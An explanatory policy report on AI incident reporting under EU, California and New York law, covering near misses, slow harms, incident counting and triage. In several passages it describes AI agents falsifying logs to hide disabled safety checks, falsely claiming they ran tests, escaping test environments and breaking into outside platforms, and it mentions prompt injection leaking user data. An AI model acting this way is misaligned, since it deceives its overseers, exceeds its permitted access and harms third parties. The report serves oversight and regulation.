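The deadlines are outer limits. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established that the system probably caused the harm or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects this. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission's draft would apply this limit only if the event is also a serious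 incident.

A *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work, must tell the provider about a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance would give it 24 hours to do so. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's duties. Failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

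Companies have had to prepare without final guidance, which the Act required the Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the final version was still unpublished in the summer of 2026. The draft leaves some examples blank, and Latham & Watkins expected the Commission to refine it further. The limits that the draft sets on the four harms, including "large scale", are therefore only proposals.

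### What the EU postponed

The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026, but the incident reporting rules in Article 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The delayed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements that such systems must meet, and most of the duties of the companies that make and use them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

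The EU did not defer Article 73, but for now the article seems to have nothing to apply to. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the sections that the EU postponed. A company that sells recruitment software can already find its product in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it might choose to report incidents before it has to. But an authority would struggle to fine the company for not reporting one, because the law does not yet classify its system as high-risk.

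Many existing systems may stay outside the duty even after 2027. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.) For example, if a hiring tool that a private employer bought in 2026 and nobody redesigned were rejecting women on a large scale in 2029, its provider would apparently not have to report this under Article 73.

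### A separate duty for the most capable models

Another reporting duty already applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 55 requires providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, in practice the most capable models, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not postpone them. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the rules took effect.

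What counts as a serious incident is less clear for models. The definition in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and a model is only one component of a product. The European Commission points to its guidelines and to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to help show that they comply. It also published a reporting template for these incidents in November 2025. The four harms are presumably still the starting point, since it would make little sense to treat a death as serious when it involves a product but not when it involves the model inside.

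This duty has a major advantage over Article 73 because it does not depend on what people use the model for. It can cover a general chatbot that nobody sells for a high-risk purpose.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by a training computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's four kinds of *critical safety incident*.

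| Event | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |

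The developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This rule only shortens the deadline, so an event that endangers someone's life is not reportable unless it is one of the four kinds.

According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The paper also lists property damage among the results that make a theft of model weights reportable under SB 53, whereas Sidhu and colleagues do not.

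On either account, the rule about weights is badly suited to theft. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and a thief who copies them can run the model on his own computers, where the developer cannot see how it is used. If he uses it to injure someone a year later, the theft becomes reportable, but the developer may never find out. Gomez and colleagues argue that some events are dangerous enough to report before any harm appears. They compare these events to smallpox, since countries must report even a single case to the World Health Organization.

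Under SB 53, only the clause on deception can make an incident reportable when nobody has been harmed. It could cover an agent that writes false entries in its activity log so that its developer will not notice that it has switched off a safety check. The clause does not apply if a programming agent falsely tells a customer that it has run tests, because the agent deceived the customer and did not interfere with the developer's controls.

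The other conditions make the clause narrower than it looks. Researchers often tempt models to deceive them, and the clause sensibly excludes such tests so that developers don't have to report every successful one to the state. The requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is more troublesome. The developer judges, at least at first, whether a deception meets it, and a company that considers its model too weak to cause a catastrophe could conclude that no deception by the model will ever qualify.

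New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act set a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final, amended version uses California's term and its four kinds of event. A developer that reports to one state will therefore seldom need a separate analysis for the other.

California may soon require developers to report more. Experts convened under Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-9-26 have recommended changes to the state's AI safety laws. Their recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The definition in SB 53 applies until legislators change it.

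The purpose of SB 53 is a good argument for widening the range of harms that developers must report. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence about risks that legislators can use when writing later laws. The report adds that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the law mostly requires reports of deaths and injuries, it will produce little evidence until people have been hurt.

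### Too vague to test, or too high to reach

A legal threshold can miss real failures if it is too vague or too high. Gomez and colleagues find that the threshold in the EU's law is so vague that a company cannot tell whether an event has crossed it, and that California's is so high that serious harm falls below it.

The EU's clause on infringements of obligations has been cited as an example of vagueness. To use it as a trigger for reporting, a company's staff would need to list every EU law that protects fundamental rights, decide what would break each one, and work out how to detect those breaches in the company's data. To find discrimination in a chatbot's advice about job applications, for instance, somebody has to compare the advice that different people received and apply equality law to the difference, because a log doesn't label it as an infringement.

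Gomez and colleagues make a similar complaint about "serious harm to a person's health". The Commission's draft helps a good deal here, because its test of whether someone went to hospital is clear. But that test is most useful to a doctor. A chatbot's developer can see the conversation but not the hospital record, so it may be unable to apply even a precise medical test.

California's numerical thresholds are easy to understand, but they exclude some serious harms. A failure that seriously injures 40 people and does $900 million of damage falls below both thresholds. It would be reportable only if it also involved stolen weights, a loss of control or a model that deceived its developer. Gomez and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a security breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

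Each of these faults also has a benefit. A vague clause can cover harms that nobody foresaw when the law was written, and a high threshold keeps a small office from receiving more reports than it can handle. The Commission's draft shows how hard it is to avoid one fault without introducing the other. It limits the rights clause to infringements that are significant and on a large scale, to prevent too many minor reports, but companies now have to guess what "significant" and "large scale" mean.

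The evidence for these criticisms is mostly analytical. Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight-part framework on ten incidents and compared existing laws with the results. They did not count incidents that companies had failed to report, so they cannot show how much harm the thresholds miss.

They suggest a middle course, taken from the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires these firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Its thresholds measure several things at once:

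- More than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected.
- The failure lasts longer than 24 hours.
- It affects two or more EU member states.
- It costs more than €100,000.

A breach that exposes the records of 10,000 clients affects 20% of clients at a bank with 50,000, which is above the first threshold. At a bank with five million clients, the same breach affects 0.2% and falls below both client thresholds, but it would still exceed the financial threshold if it cost the bank more than €10 per affected client. Staff can find most of these figures in the bank's own records.

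DORA's numerical thresholds would be hard to apply to chatbots. They suit events such as outages, where a bank can count how many clients could not log in and for how long. When a chatbot tells parents the wrong dose of a medicine, there is no outage to time, and the developer does not know how many of them gave that dose to a child. But the developer could search its logs for conversations that contained the error, so it could apply a threshold based on how many people received a dangerous answer, though this would be less exact than one based on injuries.

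### Three cases under each law

The table gives the most likely answers for three kinds of event. The answers for Article 73 assume that the postponed rules on high-risk systems already apply, so that the comparison is fair.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most capable models (Article 55) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies after long conversations with a general chatbot | No | Probably, if there is reason to think the chatbot contributed | No |
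| A breach exposes 10,000 users' conversations with a general chatbot | No | Unclear | No |
| Agents break into outside systems during tests | Probably not | Unclear | Only if a model deceived its developer |

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. Other families have brought similar suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities.

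A death is the clearest of the EU's four harms, but Article 73 would not cover most of these cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in surgery, but not ordinary conversation with a general chatbot. A chatbot sold as a medical device for treating depression would be high-risk, but the company selling it would report a death under the medical device rules instead.

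Article 55 is the more promising route because it applies to the model regardless of how it is used. Causation is hard to establish, however. Someone may have had suicidal thoughts before he opened the chatbot, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. Gomez and colleagues found that they could not determine from any single exchange whether harm would have happened without the AI, and could assess such harm only by considering many interactions together. For high-risk systems, Article 73 sensibly requires providers to report a death as soon as they suspect a link. If the AI Office expected the same for models, developers would have to report many cases in which the cause was still in dispute. But a company facing a lawsuit has a reason not to put its suspicions in writing.

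The ten-day deadline could also allow a developer to report a death months after it happened, if the developer learned of it late. Adam Raine died in April, four months before his parents sued. A developer that first learned of such a death from the court papers would have ten days from then to report it.

California's and New York's definition does not cover a suicide encouraged by a chatbot. One death is far below the level of a catastrophe, nobody stole the weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide against its training is out of its developer's control, and that the "loss of control" clause requires only one death. That reading seems strained, because the clause is listed alongside thefts and catastrophes. California does address companion chatbots, but in legislation separate from SB 53.

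Suppose attackers obtain 10,000 users' private conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, and the conversations appear online. Many of the users had discussed their health or their marriages, and some become severely anxious as a result of the exposure.

The event falls far short of being reportable under SB 53. Property damage would have to average $100,000 per user to reach $1 billion, and embarrassment is not property damage. More than 50 people might well suffer psychologically, but anxiety probably does not count as serious injury. The clause on theft does not apply either, because the attackers took conversations rather than model weights.

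In the EU, whether the company must report the incident under AI law depends largely on how the attackers got in. If they found an unlocked database, the AI system arguably did not cause the harm, and this was an ordinary data breach at an AI company. If they used a prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal other people's conversations, the model's behaviour led to the harm, and two of the four clauses might apply. A single user who could no longer work or look after himself might satisfy the draft's test for serious psychological disease. Privacy and data protection are also fundamental rights, though it is unclear whether 10,000 victims count as "large scale". The company would probably have to notify a data protection authority in either case, because EU privacy law has its own rule on breaches of personal data. That makes the gap matter less in practice, but a privacy regulator may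 have little interest in why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. By November the Governor of California was citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

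According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has mentioned a hack by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

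These events are alarming but hard to fit into the four harms in European law. An agent that breaks into a company's server without changing anything has not killed anyone, destroyed property or disrupted a power supply. If it read many people's personal data, the rights clause might apply. Otherwise, the duty to report under Article 55 depends on whether the Code and the Commission's guidelines extend "serious incident" beyond the four harms when a model is involved. Article 73 also fits poorly because it covers high-risk systems on the market, and these agents were being tested.

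California's clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, though it otherwise seems to fit such an event. Tricking an outside platform into granting access is not enough to meet the clause on deception. An agent that also hid its actions from its developer's monitoring may have met that clause's main condition. The exclusion for tests would probably not exempt the developer from reporting, because these tests were meant to measure ability, not to provoke deception. The nineteen events at the AI Security Institute may be harder to fit under the clause, because it refers to deception "against the frontier developer" and so might not cover a model that deceived a government tester in the same way.

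The Commission's questions do not establish that either company broke the law or missed a deadline, since a regulator can ask about events that nobody was obliged to report. But it must first learn of those events, and in this case the companies had already published accounts. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check. Incident reporting also depends on what developers disclose, because the developer is usually the first to know what its agent did and the first to decide whether the event fits the definition.

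## Near misses, slow harms and how to count them

AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and nobody is known to have died or been injured as a result. Some people would call those break-ins incidents, and others would call them near misses. The organisations that collect reports also disagree about this, about whether harm that builds up slowly is an incident, and about how many incidents to record when one fault affects a thousand people.

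### Three definitions of an incident

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it need not be serious. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, a category that includes near misses.

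The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" if an AI system played a part in it. It puts harm that has not yet occurred or been detected in a separate category called issues.

The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Under this definition, the event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and it must cause or potentially cause harm. The harm requirement seems recent, because an earlier wording in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) does not mention it.

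| Definition | Near miss | Harm that builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A hazard | An incident, because a "circumstance or series of events" is enough |
| AI Incident Database | An incident | An incident if editors can trace a specific episode |
| AIAAIC | An incident, if it becomes public | Not an incident, if one takes "sudden" literally |

It can be hard to say whether harm has occurred. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors of the AI Incident Database held these reports back until someone could document a case of mistaken identity. They could instead have treated the system's presence alone as a privacy violation, in which case harm had already occurred.

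### Why aviation collects near misses

The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model, where an "incident" is an event that makes an accident much more likely. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them.

The best argument for recording near misses is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974, which followed a misunderstanding between its crew and air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a similar crash, but Koteskey explains in *ASRS Reporting* that United had no way to share what it had learned with TWA or anyone else.

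The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which keeps their identities confidential and does not regulate airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" and can waive the penalty for a violation, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists conditions for this protection, including that the person reported within 10 days and did not commit another violation that the FAA acted on in the previous five years.

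NASA's reporting system generally receives over 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* reported that officials expected about 243 safety alerts that year from more than 100,000 reports. That is roughly one alert for every 400 reports, which gives some idea of how much reading it takes to find a warning worth sending out. The other reports are not necessarily wasted, since NASA's staff also use them for research.

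Flying has become far safer since 1970, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reporting.

Sidhu and colleagues say that nothing comparable is in wide use for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Apart from SB 53's clause on deception, the laws on AI incidents mostly apply only once harm has occurred. Some researchers want mandatory reporting to cover near misses as well.

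Copying aviation's legal protection would be difficult. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. AI companies also have to worry about private lawsuits. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) notes that safety data can also bear on product liability. If a company records that its agent nearly deleted a customer's files, lawyers for a customer who later loses files will want to see that record. A regulator can waive its own fines, but it usually needs new legislation to keep such a record out of court.

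Individuals also have different incentives to report in aviation and AI. A pilot who strays from his assigned altitude reports it partly because the immunity protects his licence. A clerk who notices that an AI accounting agent has prepared a payment to the wrong supplier has done nothing wrong, so immunity gives her no reason to report it.

### When almost any bad answer is a near miss

The main objection to counting near misses is that a chatbot produces too many of them. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 1,000 contains an answer that could hurt someone who acted on it. That makes 100,000 near misses a day, about the number of reports NASA receives in a year.

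The OECD's word "plausibly" does little to reduce this number. Someone who reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia could plausibly repeat it in a job interview and miss out on the job because of it. A workable limit has to separate such a case from the accounting agent's payment.

Programmes could count an event as a near miss only if one more ordinary step would have caused harm. The payment qualifies, because the clerk had only to approve it. A chatbot's answer also qualifies if it recommends an adult dose to the parent of a sick child, even if the child falls asleep before taking the medicine. The same answer to a nursing student who asks for practice would not count, because there is no patient. This seems right, but the two conversations may be worded identically, leaving the developer unable to tell them apart. People will also disagree about which steps are ordinary. Some programmers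 normally run a chatbot's code without reading it, while others consider that reckless.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to accept a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. A wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody relies on is usually an issue or just a product error.

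This rule keeps the numbers down, but it is harder to apply when the safeguard is a person. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. If the accounting product requires a clerk to approve each payment, she is arguably part of the system, and the rule would then exclude the wrong payment from the database.

That would lose useful information, because the failures a safeguard catches are evidence about those it misses. If clerks notice 95% of wrong payments, about one goes through for every 19 they stop. A company that sees its clerks stopping more payments each month should expect more losses too, even if it has not yet found any. The database's limit may suit a public archive, but the developer of the accounting agent should want to hear about every payment the clerks stop.

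Gomez and colleagues would issue an alert about a near miss if it revealed a kind of failure that could affect other systems or countries. An alert is one step below escalation. Their example is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the potential harm at 4 or 5.

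The "one more step" rule seems the best starting point for a reporting programme, provided the harm would have been serious and a real person or organisation was exposed to it. These conditions exclude the capital of Australia and nursing student examples. The rule would still admit many reports of wrong doses, but those are worth knowing about.

### Harm without an event

Suppose that in January a woman starts talking to a chatbot every night. Over the following months she sleeps less, stops seeing her friends and comes to believe the chatbot is sending her secret messages. In June she goes into hospital. No single conversation caused this, and each transcript might look harmless to a reviewer.

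Event-based definitions tend to capture slow harm only when it ends in something dramatic. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would date this incident by the harmful event or, if the episode was ongoing, by the first documented harm. That would probably be her admission to hospital, so six months of decline would be recorded under a single date in June. If she had become just as ill but stayed at home, there might be no record at all.

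Slow harms caused by governments raise the same problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relied partly on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of fraud. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) could not establish when the algorithm entered the process, which would mark the start of the incident. Its end is also unclear, because many children went into foster care and families remained in financial trouble. The European Commission's reporting template includes a field for the end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

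The OECD's definition handles such cases better. Perset and Aranda explain that the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" allows for small incidents that accumulate into a serious one. But the definition leaves open who should notice the accumulation.

Gomez and colleagues call harms of this kind *standing conditions*, meaning continuing harms that are each minor but affect a large population. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure shows that a chatbot made anyone ill. Any group of several hundred million people includes many who are unwell, and some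 of them may turn to a chatbot because they are unwell. But if chatbots were making a tenth of those 500,000 people worse, no rule based on single events would detect it.

A small bias can be even harder to see. Suppose a chatbot advises people on what salary to ask for, and its figure for women is on average $500 a year too low. If a million women follow the advice and get what they ask for, they lose $500 million a year in total. None of them could detect the bias from her own conversation, because the advice also varies with job, city and experience.

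A statistician would need many of these conversations to find the bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, they would need about 16σ²/*d*² answers from each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is $10,000 and *d* is $500, that comes to 6,400 women and 6,400 men. A researcher could find the bias with far fewer answers by sending the same question twice and changing only the person's sex, but they would have to suspect the bias first.

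Even then, the finding might not count as an incident. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database indexed harms to society as a whole, such as YouTube allegedly recommending more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The 2026 guide seems stricter. In it, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. The salary bias would then be an issue, despite costing women $500 million a year.

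### Finding a pattern in many small reports

One proposal is to collect complaints that prove little individually and look for a pattern among them. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jessica Dai and colleagues on using individual reports to detect systemic harm.

The basic idea is to compare the people who complain with the people who use the product. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, and the developer receives 200 complaints about its salary advice. If men and women were equally affected and equally likely to complain, about 100 complaints would come from women, give or take 14. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 140.

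However, women might be more willing to report. If they were twice as likely as men to complain about the same experience, they would file about 133 of the 200 complaints on average, and 140 would be unremarkable. So the developer should treat such a pattern as a reason to run a proper test, not as proof of bias. The method also requires people to notice that something is wrong, and the women with slightly low salary figures probably would not.

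Another approach is to group incidents by cause before judging how serious they are. The EU's DORA rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapt this for AI, so that a hundred minor events caused by the same technical fault within a set period are assessed as one larger event.

One proposal for standing conditions is to monitor them against a tolerance, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure each one continuously, and report any unusual rise in its rate. At present, their figures are occasional snapshots that use different categories, so nobody can combine or compare them.

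This would catch a model update that suddenly made vulnerable users worse. But a rate of harm that is high from the start and stays level becomes the baseline and never triggers a report. The Bank of England's rules require firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. An AI developer could likewise set an absolute limit on the rate of harm, as well as watching for changes. Regulators would probably need to approve the limit, since a developer has an interest in setting it high.

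### One error, forty products, a thousand wrong answers

Suppose an update makes a model swap the day and the month, so it reads 4 March as 3 April. Forty companies use the model in their booking services. These services give the wrong date to a total of 1,000 customers, all of whom miss their appointments.

A model fault that causes 1,000 wrong answers across 40 companies' products is one incident if one counts faults, 40 if one counts affected products, and 1,000 if one counts wrong answers. Each count is useful because the model's developer has one fault to repair, 40 companies have customers to notify, and 1,000 people may want compensation.

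The choice can reverse a trend. The following figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 10 | 4 | Down 60% |
| Affected products (5 per fault, then 40) | 50 | 160 | Up 220% |
| Wrong answers (20 per product, then 25) | 1,000 | 4,000 | Up 300% |
| Total answers given | 10 million | 100 million | Up 900% |
| Wrong answers per million | 100 | 40 | Down 60% |

The developer and a consumer group could both truthfully announce their findings, the first that faults had fallen by 60% and the second that harm had quadrupled. The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the next answer. McGregor makes the same distinction for self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while causing more crashes in total because more of them are on the road.

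The AI Incident Database would probably record the booking error once. Its editors give each incident one number and attach every news story about it as a report. They can group later events of the same kind under that number as variants. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced variants because editors could not investigate every repetition separately. They proposed writing a variant's number after a decimal point, so AIID:2000.7 would be a variant of incident 2000.

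A variant must involve the same system as the original incident, but it is unclear whether 40 booking services that share a model count as one system. Atherton and McGregor define a system to include its interface and workflow, which would make the services 40 separate systems. They also exclude ordinary inconvenience, which would rule out a missed haircut but perhaps not a missed hospital appointment.

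Incident counts depend heavily on editors' judgement. In the cases that Gomez and colleagues studied, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. All of this was recorded under one incident number, while a set of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence has four. Both choices are defensible, because the guide lets editors record a campaign and also list parts of it separately when that helps people find them. But anyone who adds up incident numbers will count the Russian operations four times and the Grok images once.

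Counting reports instead of incidents would not solve this. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which describes the database's original design, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. The number of reports therefore partly reflects what interests journalists. By May 2026 the database had collected 6,173 reports over eight years, fewer than the number of images Grok's users made in an hour at the peak.

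Software may help editors handle the volume of reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to match new reports automatically to existing incidents with similar content. Editors would still have to decide whether two similar reports describe one event or two.

These problems also affect research that uses the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds that use of AI is rising much faster than incidents. The researchers acknowledge that their incident index mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits, without separating near misses. The finding held when they varied their assumptions, but part of the gap could come from limits on how many incidents get recorded. If a fixed number of editors can process only so many cases a year, recorded incidents will grow more slowly than use, whether or not the technology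 is getting safer. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating the database's totals as safety rates.

### Do two people classify the same event alike?

In their July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues list most of these questions as unsolved. They ask what separates an incident from a near miss, when an incident starts and finishes, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. They ask the same about harm spread across many people or many deployments of one model. They also ask how to check whether a definition is good.

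A definition can be tested by having two people apply it to the same event and checking whether they agree. Nobody seems to have published an agreement rate for deciding what counts as an AI incident. Paeth and colleagues come closest, in discussing a CSET scheme that sorts entries into harm events, near misses and issues. They report that clearer definitions and more examples reduced disagreement between the people applying the scheme but did not remove it, partly because those people had different cultural and personal experiences. They do not say how large the disagreement was.

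A simple percentage of agreement could be misleading. Suppose two editors each accept 90% of submissions as incidents. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would accept 81% of the submissions and both would reject 1%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the editors actually agreed on 90% of submissions, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study showed about the same level of agreement on whether an answer broke OpenAI's Model Spec.

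The test would require few resources. Two editors could use the 2026 guide to classify the same 200 submissions separately as incidents, issues or neither, and publish how often they agreed. They could then repeat the test with only near misses and slow harms, where agreement is likely to be lowest.

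## Missed failures against floods of trivial reports

If two editors agree on all 200 submissions, their rule is clear, but it may still turn away serious failures or let in so many trivial ones that nobody has time to read them all.

A reporting criterion can wrongly reject a serious report or accept a trivial one. A stricter criterion usually accepts fewer trivial reports but rejects more of the serious ones. Automated monitors involve the same trade-off. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe a monitor at Microsoft that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults, but engineers would also have to investigate more false alarms, which would delay their work on real faults.

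### How a broad rule can find fewer failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people could send a developer 10,000 reports, of which 100 matter. The developer's staff have time to review 1,000.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Important reports accepted | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other reports accepted | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 2,970 of 9,900 (30%) |
| Total to review | 258 | 3,065 |
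| Important reports found in 1,000 reviews | 60 | About 31 |

The broad rule rejects only five important reports, while the narrow rule rejects 40. But staff have time to review only a third of the reports the broad rule accepts, so if they take them in random order, they find about 31 important ones. Under the narrow rule, they review every accepted report and find all 60 important ones. They would need time for about 1,940 reviews to find that many under the broad rule.

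Quick early sorting reverses this result. Suppose a full review takes half an hour, so the staff have 500 hours. Someone first skims each of the 3,065 reports for a minute and discards 90% of the unimportant ones, along with 5% of the important ones by mistake. The skimming takes 51 hours, and reviewing the remaining 387 or so reports takes another 194. The staff now find about 90 important reports and have about half their time left. However, the skimming has to be reasonably accurate. If it discarded half of the important reports, the staff would find about 48, fewer than under the narrow rule.

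Even without skimming, the staff could use the narrow rule to decide what to read first. They would review the 258 reports that meet it, then spend their other 742 reviews on other reports that the broad rule accepts. If the broad rule accepts everything that the narrow one does, they would find about nine more reports that are important, for a total of 69. This is better than using either rule alone, which is a good reason to use strict criteria to set priorities instead of to reject reports.

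A narrow rule can also stop working without anyone changing it. If AI tools made reports so easy to write that the number of unimportant ones rose tenfold, 2,040 reports would qualify under the narrow rule, and staff would find only about 29 of the 60 important ones.

### Bounties that closed or changed in 2026

Several bug bounties for ordinary software had a similar problem. Their experience is useful evidence for AI developers because the people running them could not keep up with the reports, even though software has a fairly settled definition of a vulnerability.

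Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program covers software that Google publishes for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. It opened in August 2022 and has paid between $100 and $31,337 per report, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026 Google complained of a surge in AI-generated reports. Some gave invented explanations of how to trigger a fault, and others described real coding mistakes that could do little harm, such as mistakes in code that never runs. Google then asked for stronger proof in some cases and stopped paying for some lesser faults, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026).

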